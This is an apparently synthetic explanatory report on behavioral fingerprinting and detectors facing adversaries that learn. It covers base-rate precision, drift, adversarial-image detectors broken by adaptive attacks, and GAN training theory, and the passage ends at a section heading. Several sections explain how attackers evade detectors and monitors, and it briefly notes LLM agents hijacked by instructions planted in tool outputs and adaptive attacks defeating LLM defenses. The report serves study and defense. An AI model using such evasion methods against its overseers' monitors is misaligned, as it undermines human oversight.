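# Behavioral fingerprinting against adversaries that learn

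## What behavioral fingerprinting is, and what changes when its target learns

Behavioral fingerprinting means identifying a person or program from patterns in what it does. Such a pattern is called a behavioral fingerprint, and it can come from any record of actions or outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, lists mouse movements, keystroke patterns and touch gestures among the signals that distinguish one website visitor from another. Unlike a password, a behavioral fingerprint doesn't require cooperation, because people and programs produce it while doing other things.

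Typing rhythm is the standard example of behavioral fingerprinting. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) classes it as a behavioral biometric, a measurement of what a person does rather than of a fixed bodily trait such as the iris. The usual measurements are dwell time (how long a key stays down) and flight time (the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next).

Spending can identify people too. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people in *Unique in the shopping mall*. They found that the places and times of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the cardholders.

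Writing style has the longest history of the three. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) recounts how Mosteller and Wallace, in 1963, took twelve *Federalist* papers that either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written and counted 70 function words in them, the small grammatical words that writers use with little thought. Style also gave away J.K. Rowling as the novelist "Robert Galbraith", a case that *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) calls perhaps the most famous modern one. Such work no longer needs a specialist. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a language-model agent that re-identifies pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News from their profiles and conversations, a job that would take a human investigator hours. (The agent uses what people write about as well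 as how they write.)

Hamilton and Madison wrote under a pseudonym, but neither tried to disguise how often he used particular words. Behavioral fingerprinting becomes difficult when the target knows that someone is measuring such patterns.

### How a detector works

A detector is a rule or trained model that scores behavior and flags it when the score passes a threshold. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes most of the steps in building one. The researchers wanted to tell human visitors to a website from AI browsing agents, programs in which a language model operates a web browser for a user. They built a website with a script that logged typing, scrolling and mouse events, and from each recording they computed 50 numerical features, such as the delay between keystrokes. Every agent and every human participant got a private copy of the site, so the researchers could label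 each case. They then trained a classifier on the labeled cases, keeping back 20% for testing.

A detector that gives a yes-or-no answer also needs a threshold, θ. If x stands for the features of one case and f(x) for its score, the detector flags the case when f(x) is at least θ. The miss rate is the share of adversarial cases that the detector fails to flag, and the catch rate is the share that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Whoever chooses θ has to trade one error for the other, because lowering θ reduces misses but adds false positives.

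Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with a single number, the AUROC. It is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial case above a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Total variation distance measures how much two behaviors differ, regardless of the detector used. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose a person's key presses are short, medium and long in 50%, 30% and 20% of cases, and a program's in 20%, 30% and 50%. The probability of a short press differs by 30 percentage points, and no event differs by more, so the distance is 0.3. A flag from the detector is also an event, so a detector that sees one key press can have a catch rate at most 30 points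 above its false-positive rate. A detector that sees many presses can do better, because small differences accumulate. But if the program copies the person's distribution exactly, including sequences of presses, the distance is zero and the catch rate equals the false-positive rate, so a flag does not help distinguish the program from the person.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector with good error rates can still be wrong about most of the sessions it flags. If a website has 100,000 sessions and 1 in 1,000 is malicious, there are 100 malicious sessions and 99,900 legitimate ones. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones raises 1,089 flags, of which 90, or about 8%, are correct.

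If the malicious users adapt until the detector catches only 30% of them, there are still 999 false alarms because the honest users have not changed. About 3% of the flags are now correct. The operator could lower the threshold to recover the lost catches, but that would also flag more honest users. How many more depends on how well the adversaries now blend in. The last row of the table assumes a false-positive rate of 10%.

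| Per 100,000 sessions | Malicious sessions caught | Honest sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| After adaptation | 30 | 999 | 2.9% |
| After adaptation, lower threshold | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The total number of flags falls only from 1,089 to 1,029 when the adversaries adapt. An operator who monitors that total would hardly notice that the number of correct flags had fallen by two thirds.

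The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are right, is πc / (πc + (1 − π)a), where π is the malicious share of all cases, c the catch rate and a the false-positive rate. When π is small, precision depends mainly on a. In the example, a perfect catch rate would raise precision only to 9.1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) uses the same starting figures for an imagined defense against deepfake calls, where cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about a small computer installation with a million log records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms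 to be real.

A detector's precision therefore applies only to the setting in which it was measured. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector that averaged a precision of 0.955 on two pools of data where true cases made up 82% and 100%. On a third pool, where they made up 10.5%, its precision was 0.183.

AUROC does not reflect any of this, because it does not depend on how rare the targets are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied AI agents that use tools such as mail and payment services, and that an attacker can hijack by planting instructions in the text those tools return. One of their detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 against attackers who made no attempt to avoid it. With 2% of sessions under attack, however, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every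 true one.

### Drift and adaptation

The usual way to test a detector is to run it on labeled cases that were not in its training data. The results predict future performance well only if future cases resemble the test cases. This is often close enough to true for honest users, but for adversaries it means assuming they will keep behaving as they did before anyone built the detector.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out early that nearly all learning algorithms assume the process producing the data is independent of what the analyst does with it. In its example, simple spam filters worked well at first, then spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words, and when the filters caught up, the spammers changed tactics again.

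A target that learns poses a different problem from drift, the ordinary tendency of data to change over time, though drift can also be large. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people type the same 40 passwords every week for eight weeks, and tested four methods of recognizing them by rhythm. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where a system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. It ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% across the methods within the same week, and from 25.5% to 37.1% seven weeks after enrolment. People's typing had changed even though nobody was trying to evade recognition. But the error rose steadily, by about 1.7 percentage points a week, and the ranking of the four methods never changed. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that an operator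 can pick the most accurate method and re-enrol users on a schedule.

That remedy does not carry over to an opponent that responds to the detector. Dalvi and colleagues note that methods for handling drift let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. Drift replaces Q, the old distribution of malicious behavior, with one that depends on the date. A learning adversary changes its behavior in response to feedback so that the detector flags it less often, which replaces Q with a distribution that depends on the detector, f. The adversary therefore adapts to whichever detector the operator picks as the most accurate.

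It can also be hard to detect. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who shape their transactions to match legitimate ones. A bank that monitors its incoming data for unusual shifts finds none, while its model gets steadily worse at separating fraud from legitimate transactions.

The common response to an opponent that adapts is to label new cases and retrain. A static detector is one that nobody updates while its opponent adapts. If the two sides keep taking turns training against each other, the process is called co-evolution, and a single test score is of little use for predicting the outcome.

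### What the adversary knows and what it can change

How fast an adversary learns depends on what it can see. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems partly by the attacker's knowledge. The most knowledgeable adversary has the detector itself, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which change to its behavior would lower the detector's score fastest. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to find out how a defense performs in the worst case.

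An adversary without a copy of the detector may still be able to submit cases and learn from the scores whether each change helped and by how much. Often the adversary sees only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a login succeeds, which slows learning but doesn't prevent it. According to NIST, recent methods typically evade classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. That many attempts are easy to make against a free public scanner, but much harder if each refusal makes a stolen card unusable. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware authors often submit early builds to public scanning services, read the results, and revise the code until no scanner flags it.

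An adversary that cannot query its target can train against a surrogate detector that it builds or obtains elsewhere. Success then depends on transfer, the extent to which evasion learned against one detector also works against another. Separately trained models often have similar boundaries between classes, which NIST gives as one reason transfer is possible. Researchers have evaded a commercial email filter this way, by training a copy and applying what they learned to the original. Experimenters measure transfer with a held-out detector, one not used in the adversary's training.

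None of this requires much sophistication. NIST also describes a study in which investigators reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 deliberate evasions, which used simple image edits and showed no sign of the optimization methods common in the research literature.

Knowledge is useful only if the adversary can act on it. A controllable feature is a detector input that the adversary can set as it likes. In Abbasi and colleagues' setting, the attacker writes the text that hijacks the agent and so directly controls its length, which some of their detectors use as a feature. The attacker can influence the sequence of tools the agent then calls through the goal it plants, but cannot set that sequence directly. Typing rhythm, which *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* describes as nearly impossible to replicate, now looks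 more controllable. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) points to work in which automated agents imitate human typing with generative models.

Changing its behavior can also make an adversary lose what it was after. Dalvi and colleagues model this as a penalty on each altered feature, and their adversary evades only when the total penalty is less than the gain. They note that a spammer will not rewrite a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models the same tension as a game in which the most rewarding attacks need not be the least conspicuous. In such a game, a detector can limit an attacker's gain without catching most attacks. The defender does best with a mixed strategy, which here means choosing among thresholds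 at random with fixed probabilities.

Most published accuracy figures do not account for targets that learn. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defense under test rather than reused from earlier tests. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found adaptive attackers in only one, although such attacks have repeatedly defeated well-tested detectors in the wider field.

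### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim against behavioral fingerprinting is that every behavioral detector eventually fails, meaning that its catch rate falls towards its false-positive rate. The argument is that a detector can measure only behavior, which the adversary controls, so with enough attempts the adversary can match the distribution of legitimate behavior so closely that no detector can tell the two apart.

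The weak claim is that a static detector fails against an adversary that gets feedback. It doesn't cover cases where the defender retrains the detector, uses randomization or limits the feedback, or where full imitation would defeat the adversary's purpose. The strong claim is most open to challenge in these cases, because it is true only if the adversary wins in all of them.

This report tests both claims on seven cases, from image classifiers to payment cards. A static detector that kept its catch rate against an adversary trained on its scores would be evidence against the weak claim, and therefore against the strong one. A detector that stayed effective only because its owner kept updating it would be evidence against the strong claim alone.

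## Detectors of adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph and the change is too small for a person to notice. Attackers find such changes by optimization. They start with a natural image, calculate which small adjustments to the pixels would most raise the score of a wrong class, apply them, and repeat until the classifier's answer changes.

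Researchers usually measure the change to an image by its L2 or L∞ distance. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, and papers often give it in 255ths because brightness runs from 0 to 255. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight brightness levels.

Classifying adversarial images correctly turned out to be very hard, so researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. They hoped that attacks would leave a statistical trace in the image. Such a trace would be a behavioral fingerprint of the attacker, who produces the image and can therefore change it.

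### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors that other researchers had proposed in seven papers. They used two standard collections of small images: MNIST, which has 70,000 handwritten digits in greyscale, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 color pictures of ten kinds of object. They considered three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector.
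- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has to train a surrogate on different data.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, partly because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. For example, one detector, a neural network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

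Another detector used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary most. Attacked MNIST digits stood out on the components that normally vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to an artifact of the dataset, the blank border around each digit. Border pixels in natural MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and even on MNIST the border is a controllable feature, since an attacker can leave it unchanged.

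The perfect-knowledge attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. Carlini and Wagner reduced this to a single problem that an ordinary attack could solve. Where the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the ten-class classifier into one classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". Let Z be the original classifier's highest class score and D the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. The eleventh class gets the score (D + 1) × Z. This is larger than Z when the detector flags the image, so the combined classifier outputs "adversarial"; otherwise it outputs the original classifier's top class. An ordinary attack that makes the combined classifier output the digit 3 therefore produces an image that the original classifier labels as a 3 and the detector does not flag.

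This method did not suit every detector, so Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to each one. The table gives the results, with distortion measured as the average L2 distance between the original and attacked images. Without a detector, distortion was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

| What the detector uses | Result |
|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Distortion rises to 2.26 (MNIST) |
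| A second network that reads the image | Distortion rises to 2.31 (MNIST) |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Distortion rises to 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |
| Principal components of the image | Misses attacks that change only the leading components |
| A classifier that receives only the leading components | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | Catches 62% with 37% false positives, even when the attacker ignores it (MNIST) |
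| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Finds no difference, even when the attacker ignores it |
| How typical the last inner layer's values are | Distortion rises to 3.81 (MNIST); fails on CIFAR-10 |
| Disagreement among randomized runs of the classifier | Distortion rises to 3.68 (MNIST) and 1.1 (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring the image first | No extra distortion |

The randomized detector took the most distortion to evade overall. It runs the classifier 30 times, each time switching off a random selection of units (dropout), and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then looked for changes that would fool many randomized versions at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 this took about five times the usual distortion, though people still could not see it. The detector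 of atypical inner values took slightly more distortion to evade on MNIST, where the changes were starting to become visible. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because 80% of the attacked images scored as more typical than the originals.

Carlini and Wagner called the randomized detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. Because the attacker cannot predict which units will be switched off, fooling it is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker cannot inspect. This makes attacks harder but far from impossible. When Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data between attacker and defender, attacks on the attacker's copy of the randomized detector also worked on the defender's copy 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion.

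### Why better testing did not save later defenses

The failures continued when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Those seven interfered with the calculation attackers use to improve an adversarial image, but such images still existed, and attackers could find them another way.

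*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, which their designers had tested with poor adaptive attacks, and circumvented all of them using only known techniques.

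Several of the thirteen defenses were detectors. One added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks within 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Standard attacks tend to produce images that the classifier either labels with unusual confidence or barely misclassifies, and this detector caught both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose class scores matched those of an ordinary picture of something else. The catch rate fell to 17%, and then to zero when they also accounted for the noise. At zero, the catch rate was below the false-positive rate, so a natural image was more likely to trigger the detector than an attack was.

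A second design had a separate detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first thought it would hold up. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to evade all the detectors at once, although an attacker only needs to evade the one for the class that the classifier reports. An attack on that detector alone reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. A third detector was tested with a version of a standard attack that combined four goals in one formula without balancing them and left out a usual step. A simpler search fooled the classifier on every CIFAR-10 image without setting off the detector.

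An attack can fail because the defense works or because the attack optimizes the wrong objective, and the test result is the same in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Surviving a fixed list of attacks, even adaptive ones borrowed from earlier papers, is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) report in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that only a handful of the hundreds of defenses proposed by then had lived up to their claims.

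Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as an adaptive attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke Sabre, a published defense, after correcting one line of its code. Sabre's designers replied by defining an adaptive evaluation as running several fixed attacks and reporting the worst result. This is useful as a first check, but it doesn't cover an attacker who studies Sabre.

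Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, since each has to fit its target. This now looks too strong. On the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 defenses written as exercises, though only 9 of 51 in real research code. AI agents have since become much better at working with real code.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

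Attacking every new detector by hand is slow. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to judge whether a reported result is plausible before anyone attacks the detector. The argument is a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly. Suppose also that for every altered version within distance ε of x, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Such a detector is robust on x up to distance ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is right up to distance ε/2. Take ε to be 8/255, and let x′ be an altered image that an attacker has made by moving x at most 4/255. The classifier sees only x′, and works as follows:

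1. It runs the detector on x′. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier returns the detector's label. This label is right, because x′ is well within 8/255 of x.
2. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all the images within 4/255 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.
3. The search always finds something, because the original x is itself within 4/255 of x′ and the detector accepts it.
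4. The image it finds may not be x. But it is at most 4/255 from x′, which is at most 4/255 from x, so it is at most 8/255 from x. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the label is right.

Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects an image whenever some other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacker alters an image by ε and the classifier mislabels the result, the detector rejects it, because the midpoint between the original and the altered image is within ε/2 of both and the classifier labels it correctly. However, the detector also rejects natural images on which the classifier is not robust.

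The classifier in step 2 is far too slow to use, since nobody knows an efficient way to search all those images when the detector is a neural network. Tramèr thinks even a slow robust classifier is probably hard to build, but cannot rule out that it is easy, in which case a strong detector would be no surprise. Existing robust classifiers already reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of their CIFAR-10 training images but do much worse on new ones, which suggests that they lack data more than computing power. The reduction needs no extra training data, so a detector that works at 8/255 should be about as surprising as a classifier that works equally well at 4/255.

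Tramèr converted the claims for 14 detectors this way, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly achieved 75% accuracy, counting rejected attacks as correct, up to an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The likelier explanation is that most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

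The check can expose a false claim, but a claim that passes may still be false. One of the two detectors that passed was the noise-based detector, whose designers had claimed less than the best classifiers could do. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its catch rate to zero.

Proven results fit the reduction closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites is provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for all changes up to 4/255, and a certified detector achieves 37% at 8/255. That detector is static, but on those 37% of images no attacker who stays within 8/255 can get a wrong label past it, however much feedback the attacker receives. This is a narrow exception to the weak claim that static detectors fail against adversaries with feedback, because fraudsters and bots don't have to stay within a small distance of a legitimate action. The reduction also needs a proper measure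 of distance, and Tramèr notes that it therefore doesn't cover an attacker who puts a conspicuous patch on part of the image.

### Robust images in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is the defense that has lasted. The developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the classifier and trains it to give the attacked images their correct labels. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it among the defenses that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes that it becomes harder to apply as models grow, protects poorly against kinds of image changes that were not part of the training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Some detectors of fake social media accounts also train against a changing opponent, as a later section describes.

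*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy on ordinary images for 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the most robust model scores 78.80% on ordinary images and 62.12% under attack at 4/255, while the best ordinary model reaches 91% on ordinary images. Some of the gap arises because the robust models use older or weaker designs. In comparisons between models of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the images and the type of attack.

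Defending a classifier greatly benefits anyone who expects to be attacked, since attacks reduce the accuracy of undefended classifiers to around zero. But most images that a typical operator receives are clean, and defending lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 8.5 points on average. If 100 images in 100,000 are adversarial, defending causes about 8,500 extra mistakes on clean images and prevents at most 100 on adversarial ones. This makes sense only if an adversarial mistake does far more damage than an ordinary one.

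Even these scores are upper limits, because a better attack might lower them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a group of ImageNet models with one strong attack and then with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One model's accuracy was 48.4% under the first attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Larger training runs alone are unlikely to make models as robust as people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that with existing methods, human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take thousands of years of supercomputer time.

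Progress in detection is less certain, partly because testing is still uneven. *FeatureLens* (2025) evaluates its detector on three standard attacks and a ready-made set of adversarial images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests on familiar data, new data and new attack methods, but the attacker doesn't target the detector in any of these settings. High scores in such tests show that a detector recognizes existing attacks, as the best detectors of 2017 did.

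Some recent defenses add a dummy class to the classifier, similar to the extra "adversarial" class that Carlini and Wagner defeated. Standard attacks push an image towards the wrong class that is easiest to reach. In these defenses, that is the dummy class, which the defended system treats as a harmless answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) argues that this makes the defenses look far more robust than they are.

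Other recent work does test against attackers who know about the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses such attacks in its final evaluation, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking every detector directly. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) gives figures for a detection-based defense of CLIP, a model that links images with text. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 39.6% when the attacker ignored the detector and 27.2% when the attacker also tried to evade it, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model. Evasion therefore removed about a third of the accuracy the defense had gained. When the attacker put ten times more weight on evasion, however, accuracy rose to 34.7%, because the attack had become worse at fooling the classifier. The result depends heavily on how well the attacker balances the two aims, and a more careful attack might push accuracy below 27.2%.

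*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models, where stronger adaptive attacks got past defenses that had done well on fixed sets of malicious prompts.

### Attackers with less access

Many security researchers doubt that they can learn much about real attackers from these tests. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most papers on defenses studied toy games unrelated to any specific security problem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

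The objection is strongest for systems that watch computer networks for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an intruder normally has no copy of the detector and no way to query it, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an intruder can't adjust them freely. It also cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever evaded detection with the optimization methods researchers use. They use the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients," according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

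A detector that fails a white-box test may still work for years if nobody with the necessary access and motive attacks it. But restricting access protects a detector less than it seems to. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker never saw the detector and still succeeded in most cases by training a copy. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks that use only the classifier's final decision can do as well as attacks with full access, given enough attempts.

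Intruders, like the phishers in the study that NIST describes, may not need optimization. *A No-Defense Defense* considers simple blind changes to network traffic the most practical attack, because they require neither a copy of the detector nor any queries to it. A designer who expects only such attackers can reasonably test for less than the worst case, but then has to state what access the attackers lack and make sure they don't gain it.

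## Generative adversarial networks: a detector that trains its opponent

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that a developer trains against each other. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples, usually images. The other, the discriminator, receives a mix of real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. The developer uses those estimates to adjust the generator so its next samples score higher. GAN training therefore gives the generator full access to its discriminator at every step.

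*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The discriminator is a detector, the generator is a learning adversary, and training them in turn is co-evolution. (Unlike with the detectors described so far, a high score from a discriminator means that a sample looks real.) The strong claim, that a behavioral detector eventually does no better than guessing, has its best theoretical support in the paper's proof that under ideal conditions the generator ends up copying the real distribution exactly.

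Training repeats four steps:

1. The developer draws a batch of real samples and has the generator produce a batch of its own.
2. The developer adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise its scores on the real batch and lower them on the generated one.
3. The generator produces a new batch. For each sample, the developer calculates which small changes would raise the discriminator's score.
4. The developer traces those changes back through the generator and adjusts its parameters to match.

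The discriminator can get several updates for each update of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used one, the cheapest choice.

### The best possible discriminator

Let p(x) be the probability of a sample x in the real data and q(x) its probability in the generator's output. The discriminator gives x a score D(x) between 0 and 1. Its training maximizes the average of log D(x) over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. A particular x contributes

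p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

An ideal discriminator can set D(x) separately for every x, so it can maximize each contribution on its own. At the maximum the derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which means that p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is the probability that x is real when real and generated samples are equally common.

Substituting this D into the formula shows what the generator can still change. Let m(x) be the average of p(x) and q(x). Then D(x) = p(x)/2m(x), so log D(x) = log(p(x)/m(x)) − log 2. In the same way, log(1 − D(x)) = log(q(x)/m(x)) − log 2. The two log 2 terms add up to log 4. What remains is the average of log(p/m) over real samples plus the average of log(q/m) over generated ones. Each of these averages is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs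 from another, and half their sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD. The generator therefore minimizes

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q).

The JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2 (about 0.693 with natural logarithms) when they do not overlap. The objective therefore ranges from −1.386 to 0. The generator reaches the minimum only by matching the real distribution exactly, and then the best discriminator gives every sample a score of 0.5.

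Suppose there are only two possible samples, A and B. Each makes up half of the real data, but the generator produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The best discriminator gives A a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.385 and B a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714. If it has to label samples from an equal mix of real and generated data, it labels every A as generated and every B as real. It correctly labels 80% of the generated samples and 50% of the real ones, or 65% overall. This is 50% plus half the total variation distance of 0.3, and no detector that sees one sample at a time can do better.

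Since B scores higher than A, the generator should produce more Bs. The table shows the best discriminator's response to four generators.

| Generator's output (A, B) | Scores of the best discriminator (A, B) | Best accuracy | Generator's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 0.385, 0.714 | 65% | −1.285 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.455, 0.556 | 55% | −1.376 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | −1.386 |
| 0%, 100% | 1, 0.333 | 75% | −0.955 |

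In the last row the generator has gone too far. If the discriminator's scores stayed at 0.385 and 0.714, the generator would do best by producing only B. But once retrained, the discriminator is right 75% of the time, which is worse for the generator than where it started. Goodfellow and colleagues warn against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then turn many different random inputs into the same output. Two learners that repeatedly overcorrect in response to each other may also cycle without settling, as a later section shows with numbers.

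Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the generator reaches the minimum assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and that the generator's distribution moves directly, in small steps, towards a lower objective. In practice, developers can only change the distribution by adjusting a neural network's parameters, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the convergence results then no longer apply. The proof therefore shows where an ideal generator would end up, but doesn't guarantee that an actual GAN gets there.

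### A discriminator that wins too easily

Training the discriminator almost to perfection before each update of the generator makes those updates worse in practice, although the theory suggests doing so. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that the problem arises early in training, when generated samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Its score is then close to 0 for every generated sample and hardly changes when the sample changes a little, so the generator gets almost no information about how to change its output.

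*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) showed that the problem persists as the samples improve. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its data, each time freezing the generator and training a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even after 25 passes, when the generated images were already very good. Meanwhile, the gradient used to update the generator shrank rapidly. In what Arjovsky and Bottou call the best case, it fell by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps.

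They explain this by the shape of the two distributions. A generator might turn 100 random numbers into a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values. Its possible outputs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all such images. Real photographs also seem to occupy a thin sheet, because most combinations of pixel values look like static. Two thin sheets in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never coincide over a large area, much as two curves on a page usually meet only at isolated points. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator then exists and that its score is flat almost everywhere on both sheets. The JSD stays at log 2 however close the sheets are, so it does not measure whether the generator is improving.

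A detector can therefore be very accurate and still give poor feedback. This protects its owner less than it might seem to, because the adversary can change the training signal. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed the problem by having the generator maximize log D(x) instead of minimizing log(1 − D(x)), which gives stronger gradients early in training. Arjovsky and Bottou found that these gradients become large and erratic as the discriminator improves, and that the resulting updates make the images worse. They suggest adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs, which spreads out both sheets until they overlap and makes the gradient informative again.

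Arjovsky and Bottou show that, with the best possible discriminator, the log D(x) version penalizes the generator very heavily for samples that look fake but hardly at all for leaving out whole kinds of real sample. They think this explains the common observation that GANs make convincing images with too little variety.

### A discriminator that is too small

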